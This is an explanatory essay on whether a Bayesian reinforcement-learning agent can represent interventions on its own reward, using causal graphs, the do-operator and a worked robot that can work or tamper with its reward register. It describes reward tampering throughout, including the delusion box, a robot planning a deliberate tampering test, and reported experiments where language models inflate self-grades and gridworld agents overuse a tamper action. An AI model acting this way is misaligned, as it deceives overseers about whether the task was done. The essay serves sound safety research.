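# Can a standard Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent represent interventions on its own reward signal?

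## The agent, its reward signal, and the difference between observing and setting a variable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, acts on an environment step by step, receives a number called a reward after each step, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The designer picks the rewards so that an agent that collects a lot of reward also does the intended task, such as driving a car to an address. A Bayesian agent is an idealised agent that holds a probability distribution over hypotheses about its environment, updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

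*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "reward process" for the machinery that produces an agent's reward. It typically includes a reward function (most often a program running on a nearby computer), the sensors that feed that program, and sometimes a channel through which users can update it. These are all in the same world as the agent, so its actions may affect them. Reward tampering means influencing the reward process in ways its designers did not intend. One of the paper's examples involves a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to maximise the score directly.

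Tampering is a narrower problem than agents exploiting badly chosen rewards. In Everitt and colleagues' main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a gridworld, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. An agent that found a loophole in that formula would be gaming the reward function, a problem they leave out of their analysis. An agent would be tampering if it got the program that computes the reward to count rocks as diamonds, or if it fed that program false information about what was in the goal area.

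Their analysis relies on causal graphs, in which one can set a variable from outside as well as learn its value. The usual definition of a Bayesian agent does not seem to include setting a variable this way. Whether a standard Bayesian agent can still represent an intervention on its own reward depends a good deal on exactly what these terms mean.

### The Bayesian agent

We can use the definition from Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018). At step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which contains an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history before step t is the string a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁, which contains all the agent's earlier actions and percepts.

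An environment hypothesis ν is one candidate account of how observations and rewards follow from the agent's actions. It assigns a probability ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) to every possible sequence of percepts, given a sequence of actions. It may do this using hidden states that the agent never sees directly. The agent has a finite or countably infinite class M of such hypotheses and a prior weight w(ν) for each, with the weights summing to 1. In AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter proposed, M contains every computable environment. Everitt and Hutter do not usually require the true environment to be among the hypotheses.

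The agent's overall prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the prior:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

After a history h, Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a new weight, its posterior:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(percepts in h | actions in h) / ξ(percepts in h | actions in h)

Suppose an agent can only pull a lever, and it has two hypotheses with prior weight 0.5 each. The lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, and otherwise gives nothing. Before the first pull, the agent assigns probability 0.5 to a reward. If the reward arrives, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.8, and the probability of a reward on the next pull becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

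What remains is choice. A policy π is a rule, possibly a random one, that maps each history to a next action. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent expects from following it:

V(π) = E_ξ[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | do(π) ]

Here γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. E_ξ is the expectation under the agent's mixture of hypotheses. The expression do(π) means that the policy π generates the actions. The Bayesian agent follows an optimal policy, which is one with the highest value.

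In all these formulas, the reward is a number inside the percept. The definition has no separate term for how that number was produced, so any description of the reward process must be part of the hypotheses ν. Practical agents only approximate this ideal. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that a neural network performs "less than perfect Bayesian updates on new data", and they warn against reading too much into the theory for that reason.

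### Observing a variable and setting it

A Bayesian network is a compact way of writing down a joint probability distribution. It consists of a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are random variables, together with a conditional probability table for each node. The nodes with arrows into X are X's parents. As Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, define it, the graph stands for a set of independence claims: once the parents of a variable have known values, the variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. It follows that the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

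P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) · P(x₂ | pa₂) · … · P(xₙ | paₙ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of xᵢ's parents.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the two operations on such a network with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, and the alarm prompts a security company to call. The joint distribution is

P(burglar) · P(earthquake) · P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) · P(call | alarm)

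Suppose the householder learns that the alarm is on. Conditioning is the update this calls for: discard every case in which the alarm is off and rescale the rest so that the probabilities again sum to 1. A burglar and an earthquake both become more likely, because either would explain the alarm. Now suppose the householder switches the alarm on by hand. This is an intervention, written do(alarm = on). To get the joint distribution of the other three variables under this intervention, delete the factor P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) and put "on" wherever the alarm appears in the factors that remain:

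P(burglar) · P(earthquake) · P(call | alarm = on)

The probability of a burglar stays at its original value, as it should, because switching on your own alarm is not evidence of a break-in. The probability of a call changes exactly as it did under conditioning, because the company does not know what set off the alarm.

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, describes the same operation in terms of mechanisms. He starts from a set of equations, one for each variable, each representing a process that determines the variable's value from its causes. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the others unchanged. Leaving them unchanged is the causal part of the definition, because it assumes that interfering with one mechanism does not disturb the rest.

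Confusing observing a variable with setting it can reverse a decision. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1, and patients whose ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 and over and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if younger than 0.4. On treatment 1 the threshold is lower by a fixed amount, taken here to be 0.2, so treatment 0 is better. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of those patients are old, while 25 per cent of the patients on treatment 1 do. Assigning treatments regardless of age would give recovery rates of 40 per cent on treatment 0 and 20 per cent on treatment 1. An agent that learned only from the records, and took their conditional frequencies for the effects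 of its own choices, would pick the wrong treatment.

Bareinboim and colleagues call observing a variable "seeing" and setting it "doing". They add a third category, "imagining", for questions such as what would have happened to a particular patient if the physician had chosen differently. In the rest of the argument, an intervention on a reward signal is a kind of doing.

This works only if the arrows in the graph point from causes to effects, which the definition of a Bayesian network does not require. For example, P(rain) · P(wet | rain) equals P(wet) · P(rain | wet), so a network with an arrow from rain to wet pavement represents the same distribution as one with the arrow reversed. The essay *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal* works through a larger case with rain, a sprinkler, a wet pavement and a slippery one. A standard construction procedure yields different networks from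 the same table of data, depending on the order in which the variables are added. In one of them, wet pavements and sprinklers have arrows pointing to rain. This network and the sensible one agree on every marginal and conditional probability, including a 1/4 probability of rain. But they give different answers if somebody keeps the pavement dry with a tarpaulin. Under do(wet = false), the sensible network leaves the probability of rain at 1/4, while the odd one makes it far smaller.

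So defining the do-operator takes more than a probability distribution over the variables. Everitt and Hutter note that it is defined only once a causal factorisation is specified. Similarly, Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that a modeller may choose freely among graphs that encode the same independences only if the modeller conditions and never intervenes.

Researchers disagree about what follows from this. Pearl holds that "probability calculus is insufficient" for causal claims and needs new notation, so he introduces the do-operator. Mlodozeniec and colleagues hold that ordinary probability is sufficient if the modeller writes down a joint distribution that covers both the observed situation and the one under intervention.

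### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that includes a decision-maker. In the version Everitt and colleagues use, square decision nodes represent the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes represent what the agent is trying to maximise, and round chance nodes represent everything else. Solid arrows into chance and utility nodes represent causal influence. Dotted arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what the agent knows when it decides, and its policy can depend only on that information. Chance and utility nodes have conditional probabilities, as in a Bayesian network. A decision node has none until the agent picks a policy, which it does by maximising the expected sum of the utility nodes.

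A Bayesian agent fits into this format fairly easily. An extra chance node represents its uncertainty about the environment, with arrows into the states and rewards it affects. The node's distribution is the prior over hypotheses from the earlier definition. No information link runs from the node to the decisions, because the agent does not know its value. The agent can learn about it indirectly through links from past states, actions and rewards to later decisions.

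An analyst can draw some conclusions from the arrows in such a diagram before knowing any of the probabilities. A missing arrow from X to Y means that X has no direct influence on Y, whereas an arrow means only that Y may depend on X, and it may turn out not to once the probabilities are specified. Everitt and colleagues therefore use a diagram without probabilities to rule out a reason to tamper, but never to establish one.

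### A robot that can work or tamper

A single example is enough to test most of what follows. A robot makes one choice, between "work" and "tamper". Its reward reaches it through a register, a small piece of memory that is supposed to hold 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it is not. The register can also be stuck high, in which case it holds 1 regardless. Four variables describe the situation:

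- A, the action, is either work or tamper.
- D is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
- K is 1 if the register is stuck high and 0 otherwise.
- R, the reward, is 1 if D = 1 or K = 1, and 0 if both are 0.

The probabilities of D and K depend on the action:

| Action | Task complete (D = 1) | Register stuck high (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| work | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| tamper | 0 | 0.95 |

The graph has four arrows. Once the action is fixed, D and K are independent, so completing the task doesn't change the probability that the register is stuck.

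```
          +---> D (task complete) ---+
          |                          |
A (action)                           +---> R (reward)
          |                          |
          +---> K (register stuck) --+
```

The corresponding factorisation is

P(D, K, R | A) = P(D | A) · P(K | A) · P(R | D, K)

where the last factor is always 0 or 1, since D and K between them settle the reward. Read as a causal influence diagram, A is a square, D and K are circles and R is a diamond. Nothing points into A, so the robot chooses without any prior observation. Read as part of a Bayesian agent, the whole table is a single environment hypothesis, and for the time being the robot gives it all of its prior weight.

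The designer cares about D, but the robot receives R. Everitt and colleagues similarly distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which is whatever the reward process delivers. The two differ whenever the register is stuck and the task is incomplete. A false reward does not prove tampering, because the register sticks by accident one time in ten even when the robot works. Nor can a reward of 1 alone be used to tell whether the task, the stuck register or both produced it.

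### What it could mean to represent an intervention on reward

The question of whether the robot can represent an intervention on its reward can be read in at least three ways, and the answers may differ.

On the weakest reading, the question is whether the agent can predict what will follow if it takes an action that alters the reward process. For the robot, this means assigning a probability to reward after tampering and comparing it with the probability after working. The action is the variable set from outside, and the reward follows from it through its usual causes. However, Everitt and Hutter's definition of value includes do(π), which might suggest that the ordinary agent model uses causal notation from the start. The first step is to check whether the model needs that notation.

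A more demanding reading concerns what would follow if the reward itself were set to 1, whatever its usual causes were doing. This intervention is written do(R = 1), and neither of the robot's two actions is equivalent to it. Tampering makes a stuck register likely but not certain, and it leaves the task undone. Under do(R = 1), the reward is certain to be 1, while the action, the task and the register behave as they otherwise would.

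Some statisticians doubt that such questions always have a clear meaning. In an exchange beneath his review, “The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie, Gelman (2019) wrote that the do-operator is clear to him for treatments, such as giving someone a drug, but not for observed variables in general. He gave the example of body weight, which can be lowered in several ways, some healthier than others, so "set the weight to this value" omits how the weight is changed, which matters. The same worry applies to rewards, because finishing the task and jamming the register both raise R but differ in everything the designer cares about. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, treats do(x) as an ideal intervention that makes sense even for variables nobody can set directly, and argues that it still gives useful information about the variables people can manipulate. Both points have some force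 for the robot, because do(R = 1) is well defined once the graph is, but it poorly describes what tampering would involve.

On the remaining reading, the question is whether the agent has an incentive to tamper. *Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the instrumental control incentive for this purpose. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to its reward. An outside analyst can determine whether the incentive exists by studying the agent's situation. Unlike a prediction, this conclusion need not be represented in the agent. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to act on such an incentive, and suggest that it might not.

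The next steps cover the readings in this order: predicting the effects of an action, setting the reward from outside, and the incentive to tamper.

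## Writing actions as inputs and the reward process as hidden state

The do(π) in Everitt and Hutter's definition of value is optional. A Bayesian agent does not assign probabilities to its own actions, so choosing an action is equivalent to intervening on it, and the agent can predict the consequences using ordinary probability. This also holds for actions that alter the agent's reward, provided the environment hypothesis includes the process that produces the reward.

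### Actions as inputs

An environment hypothesis ν is a collection of distributions over percepts, one for each sequence of actions. In the expression ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), "conditioning" on the actions means choosing one of these distributions. A conditional probability normally comes from a joint distribution, which here would have to include a probability that the robot tampers, but ν has no such joint distribution behind it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes actions in control and reinforcement learning as "indexes over families of distributions".

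In the example of the robot with the register, each action has four possible combinations of D (task complete) and K (register stuck). The four probabilities for working sum to 1, and so do the four for tampering. All eight sum to 2, so they can't be a joint distribution over actions and outcomes. To avoid confusion, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write a double bar, ν(e || a), when the actions are inputs.

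Actions are inputs in learning as well. After a history h of t steps, the posterior weight w(ν | h) depends on the prior weights and on the probability each hypothesis gave to the percepts, given the actions. It has no term for how likely the agent was to take those actions. Adding one would not change the posterior as long as the agent's policy depends only on the history. Every hypothesis would gain the same factor, π(a₁ | h₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · … · π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₖ is the history before step k, and it would cancel. The robot can therefore learn about its register only from the reward that follows tampering, not from having chosen to tamper. The factor would not cancel if the hypotheses disagreed about how likely the actions were, as in models that treat the agent's own actions as evidence.

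The same substitution removes do(π) from the definition of value. Over m steps,

V(π) = Σ [π(a₁ | h₁) · … · π(aₘ | hₘ)] · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) · (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵐ⁻¹rₘ)

where the sum runs over all possible histories of that length. The policy provides the probabilities of the actions, the mixture ξ provides the probabilities of the percepts, and no graph is necessary. An agent can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, give the recursion for a known environment. With the mixture in place of that environment and a discount factor added, it is

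Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + γ · max_a′ Q(hae, a′) ]

Here Q(h, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. It is zero after the last step.

Some causal assumptions remain, but they are in the set-up and not in the notation. One concerns order. Ng and colleagues require every environment to satisfy what they call the chronological condition:

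ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ | a₁…aₜ₋₁) = Σ_eₜ ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), for every choice of aₜ

The probability of the earlier percepts does not depend on what the agent does next. Another assumption is that the agent can "freely select" its actions, in the words of Everitt and colleagues. If a hidden feature of the environment influenced the choice directly rather than through the history, the policy would no longer be an outside input.

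The probabilities must also describe the effects of the agent's own choices. If a modeller copies the recovery rates from the clinic's records into ν(recovery | treatment), the treatment is still an input and the formulas still apply, but the agent will choose the worse treatment. So the ordinary model can represent the effect of each action, but does not ensure that the probabilities entered for it are correct.

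### The reward process as part of the environment

Because the reward is part of the percept, an environment hypothesis can describe whatever process produces it. Modellers often leave that process out. Everitt and Hutter note that work on partially observable decision processes commonly makes the reward a function of the state. They point out that in the real world the reward always depends on some observation of the state, and that this observation can be corrupt.

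Everitt and colleagues put the machinery back by adding variables for the parts of the reward process that may change. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard environment model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let sₜ be the state at time t, fₜ the implemented reward function, which is the one actually running at that time, and f* the intended one. Their model with a modifiable reward function is then

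- sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the state transition
- fₜ₊₁ ~ P(fₜ₊₁ | fₜ, f*, sₜ, aₜ), the change in the implemented reward function
- rₜ = R(sₜ; fₜ), the observed reward
- r*ₜ = R(sₜ; f*), the intended reward

where "~" means that the variable on the left is drawn from the distribution on the right. The second line covers legitimate updates by the user as well as interference by the agent. The agent maximises the sum of the observed rewards, so it makes no difference to the agent whether an action raises them by improving the state or by changing the function that scores it.

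The agent might leave the reward function alone and interfere with the information it receives. Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and can appear to be at its destination without going there. They model such cases as a partially observable decision process with modifiable inputs. Neither the agent nor the reward function has full access to the state. In the simplest version both receive the same observation oₜ, which depends on the state and on an observation channel cₜ:

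- oₜ = O(sₜ; cₜ)
- cₜ₊₁ ~ P(cₜ₊₁ | cₜ, sₜ, aₜ)
- rₜ = R(o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ; fₜ)

The car's bug would be an unusual value of cₜ, and exploiting the bug an action that makes this value likely.

An agent can also interfere after the reward function has produced its output. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that notices a variable in a running process whose value correlates perfectly with its own reward. It changes the variable and then encrypts the system so that nobody can change it back. Their equations model such interference with a corruption function, which maps the correct reward to the one the agent receives. The function normally leaves the reward unchanged, but it can depend on the state and the action. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a similar function that depends on the state alone. For example, if an agent always receives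 full reward in the shower, the corruption function for that state maps every true reward to 1.

None of these additions takes the model outside the class of environment hypotheses that a Bayesian agent can already hold. To see this, gather all the hidden variables into one larger state, x = (s, f, c, f*), and number the states so that xₖ is the one that follows action aₖ. The probability of a sequence of percepts is then

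ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ P(x₀) · P(x₁ | x₀, a₁) · P(e₁ | x₁) · … · P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, aₜ) · P(eₜ | xₜ)

where the sum runs over all sequences of hidden states x₀…xₜ. (If the reward function reads the whole history, the history has to be part of x as well.) This has exactly the form the agent model calls for, with actions on the right of the bar and percepts on the left, and it satisfies the chronological condition. Planning with hidden states is also standard. Any finite process of this type is equivalent to a fully observed one whose states are the agent's beliefs about x.

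*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulator from the AI company DeepMind, implements this idea with simulated physical objects instead of the separate reward channel that simulated environments usually have. In one version, the reward is the distance between two blocks along one axis. A program sets the reward by moving one of the blocks, and the agent reads it from their positions. The agent can also push the blocks. If it pushes the block that the program moves, the reward is corrupted only until the program next sets it. Pushing the other block does lasting damage, because the program keeps placing the first block relative to where the second one used to be. The simulation's ordinary physics handles both cases.

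### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had earlier given agents modelled on AIXI complete control over their own inputs. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces an observation oᵉₜ, and a "delusion box", which transforms it before it reaches the agent. The agent's action has two parts, aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ⟩. The second part acts on the inner environment, and the first is a program that the box runs:

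oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ)

The box starts with a program that passes everything through unchanged. A reinforcement-learning agent's observation includes its reward, so the agent can write a program that always outputs a reward of 1. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. To the agent, the environment with the box is one of many computable environments it assigns some probability to, and it has to discover the box by exploring.

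Ring and Orseau work out how confident the agent must be before it uses the box. Let p be its probability that the environment contains one, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box if there is one. Using the box is worth more than p · 1, since the agent gets the full reward whenever the box exists. Not using it is worth less than p · r̄ + (1 − p) · 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward in every environment that has no box. The first quantity is larger than the second once

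p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. The generous assumption makes this an upper limit on the confidence it needs, so it may start sooner. The argument is informal, and Ring and Orseau call their conclusions "statements" rather than theorems, but every step is an ordinary comparison of expected rewards, without a causal graph or do-operator.

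### Working or tampering

The robot's hidden state consists of D and K. Its reward is 1 if either of them is 1, so the calculation only has to cover four combinations:

| Task complete (D) | Register stuck (K) | Reward | Probability if it works | Probability if it tampers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

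The expected reward is 0.08 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.82 for working and 0.95 for tampering. The robot therefore tampers, even though this cuts the probability of completing the task from 0.8 to 0. On the weakest reading of the question, the answer is yes, because an ordinary Bayesian agent needs no new formalism to predict the effects of altering its reward process and to plan to alter it.

On this reading, the robot needs only the numbers 0.82 and 0.95 to choose correctly. It could have them without any variable for the register. It would then predict a high reward from tampering but could not explain where the reward came from. The hidden variables matter when someone wants to know the source of the reward, or how changing one part of the machinery would affect the rest.

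So far the robot has been certain that tampering works. Suppose it also considers a second hypothesis, that tampering has no effect on the register. Under this hypothesis, the register sticks one time in ten whatever the robot does. Tampering leaves the task undone, so it earns a reward with probability 0.1. Working has an expected reward of 0.82 under both hypotheses. If p is the probability the robot assigns to the first hypothesis, tampering has an expected reward of 0.95p + 0.1(1 − p), which exceeds 0.82 when p is above roughly 0.85.

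With equal weights, tampering is worth 0.525, so the robot chooses to work. Working won't change the weights, because both hypotheses make the same predictions about it. But if the robot tampers once and receives a reward, the weight on the first hypothesis rises to (0.5 × 0.95) / 0.525, or about 0.90, and tampering becomes the better choice.

A robot that plans ahead may decide to make this test deliberately. Suppose it faces the same choice 13 times, with the register reset each time. Working every time earns 13 × 0.82 = 10.66 on average. Tampering once, then continuing to tamper only if the first attempt earned a reward, earns about 10.67. With fewer rounds, this simple strategy earns less than working every time. The recursion for Q makes this comparison automatically, since it averages over what the robot would learn.

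Other researchers have found conditions under which tampering is always the best choice. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use an ordinary partially observable process in which the reward depends only on the observation, and the observation can depend directly on the action as well as on the state. They assume that a tampering action is always available and yields the maximum reward of 1, while every task action yields at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. A task action therefore loses at least 1 − r_task in immediate expected reward, and the agent can't make up the loss later because tampering at every step already earns the most reward possible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has a similar result for an action named REWIRE, which fixes all later rewards at a set value. Both results follow largely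 from their assumptions. The robot doesn't meet Africa and Ting's condition, since tampering earns it only 0.95, but it still prefers to tamper.

Africa and Ting also tested their prediction on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models did a task and then graded their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. When Llama's grades set its reward on a summarisation task, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92. However, the gap was already about 0.55 when the grades had no effect on reward, so much of the inflation was overconfidence. The rest fits the prediction, but it does not show that either model worked out the expected rewards, because the training method reinforces whatever has earned reward.

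An agent can tamper with its reward signal and still do its task. The robot has to choose between the two, but the agents Metoyer (2026) trained in small gridworlds for *Satisfied, Not Solving* could do both. Each agent had three simulated needs and earned reward for relieving them as well as for completing the task. One action reset all the needs to zero, which tampers with the input to the reward function but leaves the function itself unchanged.

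The total reward from relieving needs could never exceed 0.75, the level of need at the start of an episode. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each gridworld and found that in every layout, the agent could earn more than that in total by completing the task. The best routes found with the tamper action available used it once or twice and still finished the task. The trained agents did far worse. In one gridworld, only 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that reliably solved the task when the tamper action was available, compared with 71 of 80 when it was not. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use, the agents solved the task again in every run. So a calculation like the robot's shows what an ideal agent would do in a given environment, but it can be a poor guide to what a particular training algorithm will produce.

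### What makes something a reward function

A natural objection to Everitt and colleagues' model is that the designer labels certain variables as the reward function in advance, whereas in the real world the actions that affect an agent's goals are a messy subset of the actions that affect everything else. If the agent needed those labels, the model would still be treating the reward process as separate from the rest of nature.

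Everitt has replied to this complaint that the agent needs only to choose among actions, which change the state of the environment and may produce reward. "Reward function" is the analyst's name for one part of that environment. The term helps analysts separate the effects the designer wants the agent to use from those the designer doesn't.

The reply seems right for the ordinary agent. The robot's two expected rewards remain 0.82 and 0.95 if K is renamed "weather". The labels instead affect which actions count as tampering. Africa and Ting define a task-focused action as one that influences observations only by changing the state. Tampering fails this test if the robot's state consists of D alone, because it raises the probability of reward when the task is incomplete. The same action, with the same consequences, passes if the state also includes K, because it then influences the reward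 only by changing the state.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, saying that reward-function tampering cannot be identified in a standard Markov decision process because its definition depends on which part of the environment people interpret as the reward function and on conditions that the designer intended to hold. Tampering with inputs raises the same problem. An agent that holds a picture in front of a camera changes the relationship between the image and the things the task is about. It does not change the relationship between the image and the full state of the world, since the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Someone has to specify what the task is about, because the probabilities alone do not determine it.

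So the agent can predict and cause tampering without having a concept of tampering, but a designer who wants the agent to avoid it needs that concept or something that serves the same purpose.

### The mistake to look for

The most likely error in writing such a model is to make the reward signal the agent receives a fixed function of the task state. Kumar and colleagues describe this as the usual practice and say that standard formulations assume the reward an agent observes always matches the true reward. They do accept a fixed reward function as the designer's measure of how well the agent did.

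For the robot, the error is to write R = D and leave out the register. Any action added to this model can affect the reward only by affecting the task, so no action can count as altering the reward process. Working has an expected reward of 0.8 and tampering 0, so the robot works. It appears to have no reason to tamper only because the model omits the register.

Adding random errors to the reward model does not fix this. Suppose the modeller has noticed that the register sometimes reads 1 when the task is incomplete, and assigns this error a probability of 10 per cent. If the probability is the same for every action, the expected reward is 0.82 for working, as in the correct model, and 0.1 for tampering. The two models make the same predictions about everything the robot will experience while it works, so data from a robot that never tampers cannot be used to distinguish them.

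A more reliable check is to hold the task state fixed and vary the action. In the correct model, the probability of a reward when the task is incomplete is 0.1 if the robot works and 0.95 if it tampers. Both probabilities are 0 in the first faulty model and 0.1 in the second. If the probability of a reward within each task state is the same for every action, the model cannot represent tampering.

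The consequences for the agent depend on what else is in its class of hypotheses. The model with random errors makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that tampering has no effect, and a Bayesian agent can safely consider that hypothesis alongside the correct one. Even if the correct one starts with a weight of 0.01, three rewarded attempts at tampering in a row raise it to about 0.90. But if every hypothesis in the class makes the reward a fixed function of the task, Bayes' rule can only move weight between faulty hypotheses. An agent whose sole hypothesis is R = D can't update after a tampered reward, because it gave that event a probability of zero and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

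## Adding a variable that sets the reward from outside

On the more demanding reading of the question, the robot has to represent do(R = 1), and neither of its actions is equivalent to that intervention. Its model has no variable for the intervention yet, but adding one node lets the model express it as an ordinary conditional probability.

### The switch variable

The new node, F, is a switch variable with an arrow to R. When F is "idle", the reward follows from the task and the register as before. When F is "set to 1" or "set to 0", the reward is 1 or 0 respectively, regardless of the task and the register.

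```
          +---> D (task complete) ---+
          |                          |
A (action)                           +---> R (reward) <--- F (switch)
          |                          |
          +---> K (register stuck) --+
```

The probabilities for D and K stay as they were. The table for R now depends on F as well:

| Switch F | P(R = 1) if D = 1 or K = 1 | P(R = 1) if D = 0 and K = 0 |
|---|---|---|
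| idle | 1 | 0 |
| set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Statisticians call F a regime indicator. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, uses one to separate three situations in medicine: somebody gives the patient the active treatment, somebody gives the control treatment, or a process outside the statistician's control determines the treatment, which is called the idle regime. F only selects which probability distribution applies, so Dawid gives F no distribution of its own, just as an environment hypothesis gives none to the agent's actions. He adds that treating F as random does no harm as long as every conclusion is conditional on its value.

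A Bayesian agent can use either version. If F is random, it is part of the hidden state in an environment hypothesis and has a prior like the other parts.

### Conditioning on the switch

The proof that F does its job takes two lines. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the variables in a causal graph, let xⱼ be the reward, and add F as a parent of the reward only. The joint distribution is then

P(f, x₁, …, xₙ) = P(f) · P(xⱼ | paⱼ, f) · ∏_{i≠j} P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

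Now condition on F = "set to r". This means fixing f at that value and dividing by P(f), which cancels the first factor. The second factor becomes 1 if xⱼ = r and 0 otherwise, written 1[xⱼ = r]:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | F = set to r) = 1[xⱼ = r] · ∏_{i≠j} P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

The right-hand side is P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(R = r)). As in the burglar alarm example, it omits R's own factor and keeps the others unchanged. Conditioning on F = "idle" instead gives the original distribution, so adding F does not change any prediction about a reward that nobody has interfered with.

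The division requires P(f) to be above zero. If F is an input instead of a random variable, it has no probability P(f), and the second line holds without the division.

### What the proof assumes

Three assumptions went into the first line of the proof:

1. F has no common cause with the other variables, and none of them causes it. This is why its factor is simply P(f).
2. All the other mechanisms stay the same, including those of any variables that depend on the reward.
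3. F acts only on R.

In the graph, the last two assumptions both mean that F has no arrows to anything except R. They are separate assumptions because they fail for different physical reasons. Suppose an engineer sets the register by hand, and a supervisor later reads it and picks the robot's next job. The second assumption fails if the engineer has warned the supervisor, who then reacts differently to a 1 that she would otherwise have trusted. The third fails if writing to the register cuts the power to the robot's arm, because the engineer is then interfering with the task as well as the reward.

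The first assumption is the easiest to break without noticing, as the robot's original model shows. In that model K is already close to a switch, because a stuck register (K = 1) holds the reward at 1 whatever D is. If the robot is known to be working, K and D are independent, so the probability that the task is complete given K = 1 is 0.8, the same as under do(R = 1). But an observer who does not know what the robot did, and thinks working and tampering equally likely, gives a probability of 0.4 that the task is complete. Learning that the register is stuck lowers this to 0.04 / 0.525, or about 0.08, because a stuck register suggests tampering. Setting the reward from outside would have left it at 0.4. K is a poor switch for anyone who cannot see the robot's action, because the action affects both K and D.

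Dawid derives the switch from a more detailed model, which has three variables in place of each one that somebody might set: the switch, the value the variable would take if left alone, and the value it actually takes. For the robot, let N be the value the register would hold if left alone, so that N = 1 whenever D = 1 or K = 1. Then R = N if F is idle, and otherwise F sets the value of R. N remains evidence about the task even when somebody overrides the register, but R is evidence only while it is a copy of N.

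The assumptions in that version include what Dawid calls ignorability, which means that once the earlier variables and the value actually applied are known, later variables must not depend on the value that would have occurred naturally. He warns that this assumption needs strong justification in each application. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) reworks his diagrams to include independences that hold only under an intervention. For example, R no longer depends on N once F is set, although the diagram still shows an arrow between them.

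### A reward that arrives and a reward that someone imposes

Suppose that the robot works and a reward of 1 arrives with the switch idle. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the task is complete is

P(D = 1 | R = 1, F = idle) = (0.8 × 1) / 0.82 ≈ 0.976

Now suppose that somebody sets the reward to 1. The proof says to drop the factor for R and keep the others, so the probability that the task is complete is still P(D = 1 | work) = 0.8. The same two calculations for a reward of 0 differ even more:

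| What the robot learns after working | Task complete | Register stuck |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| R = 1 and F = idle | 0.976 | 0.122 |
| F = set to 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| R = 0 and F = idle | 0 | 0 |
| F = set to 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

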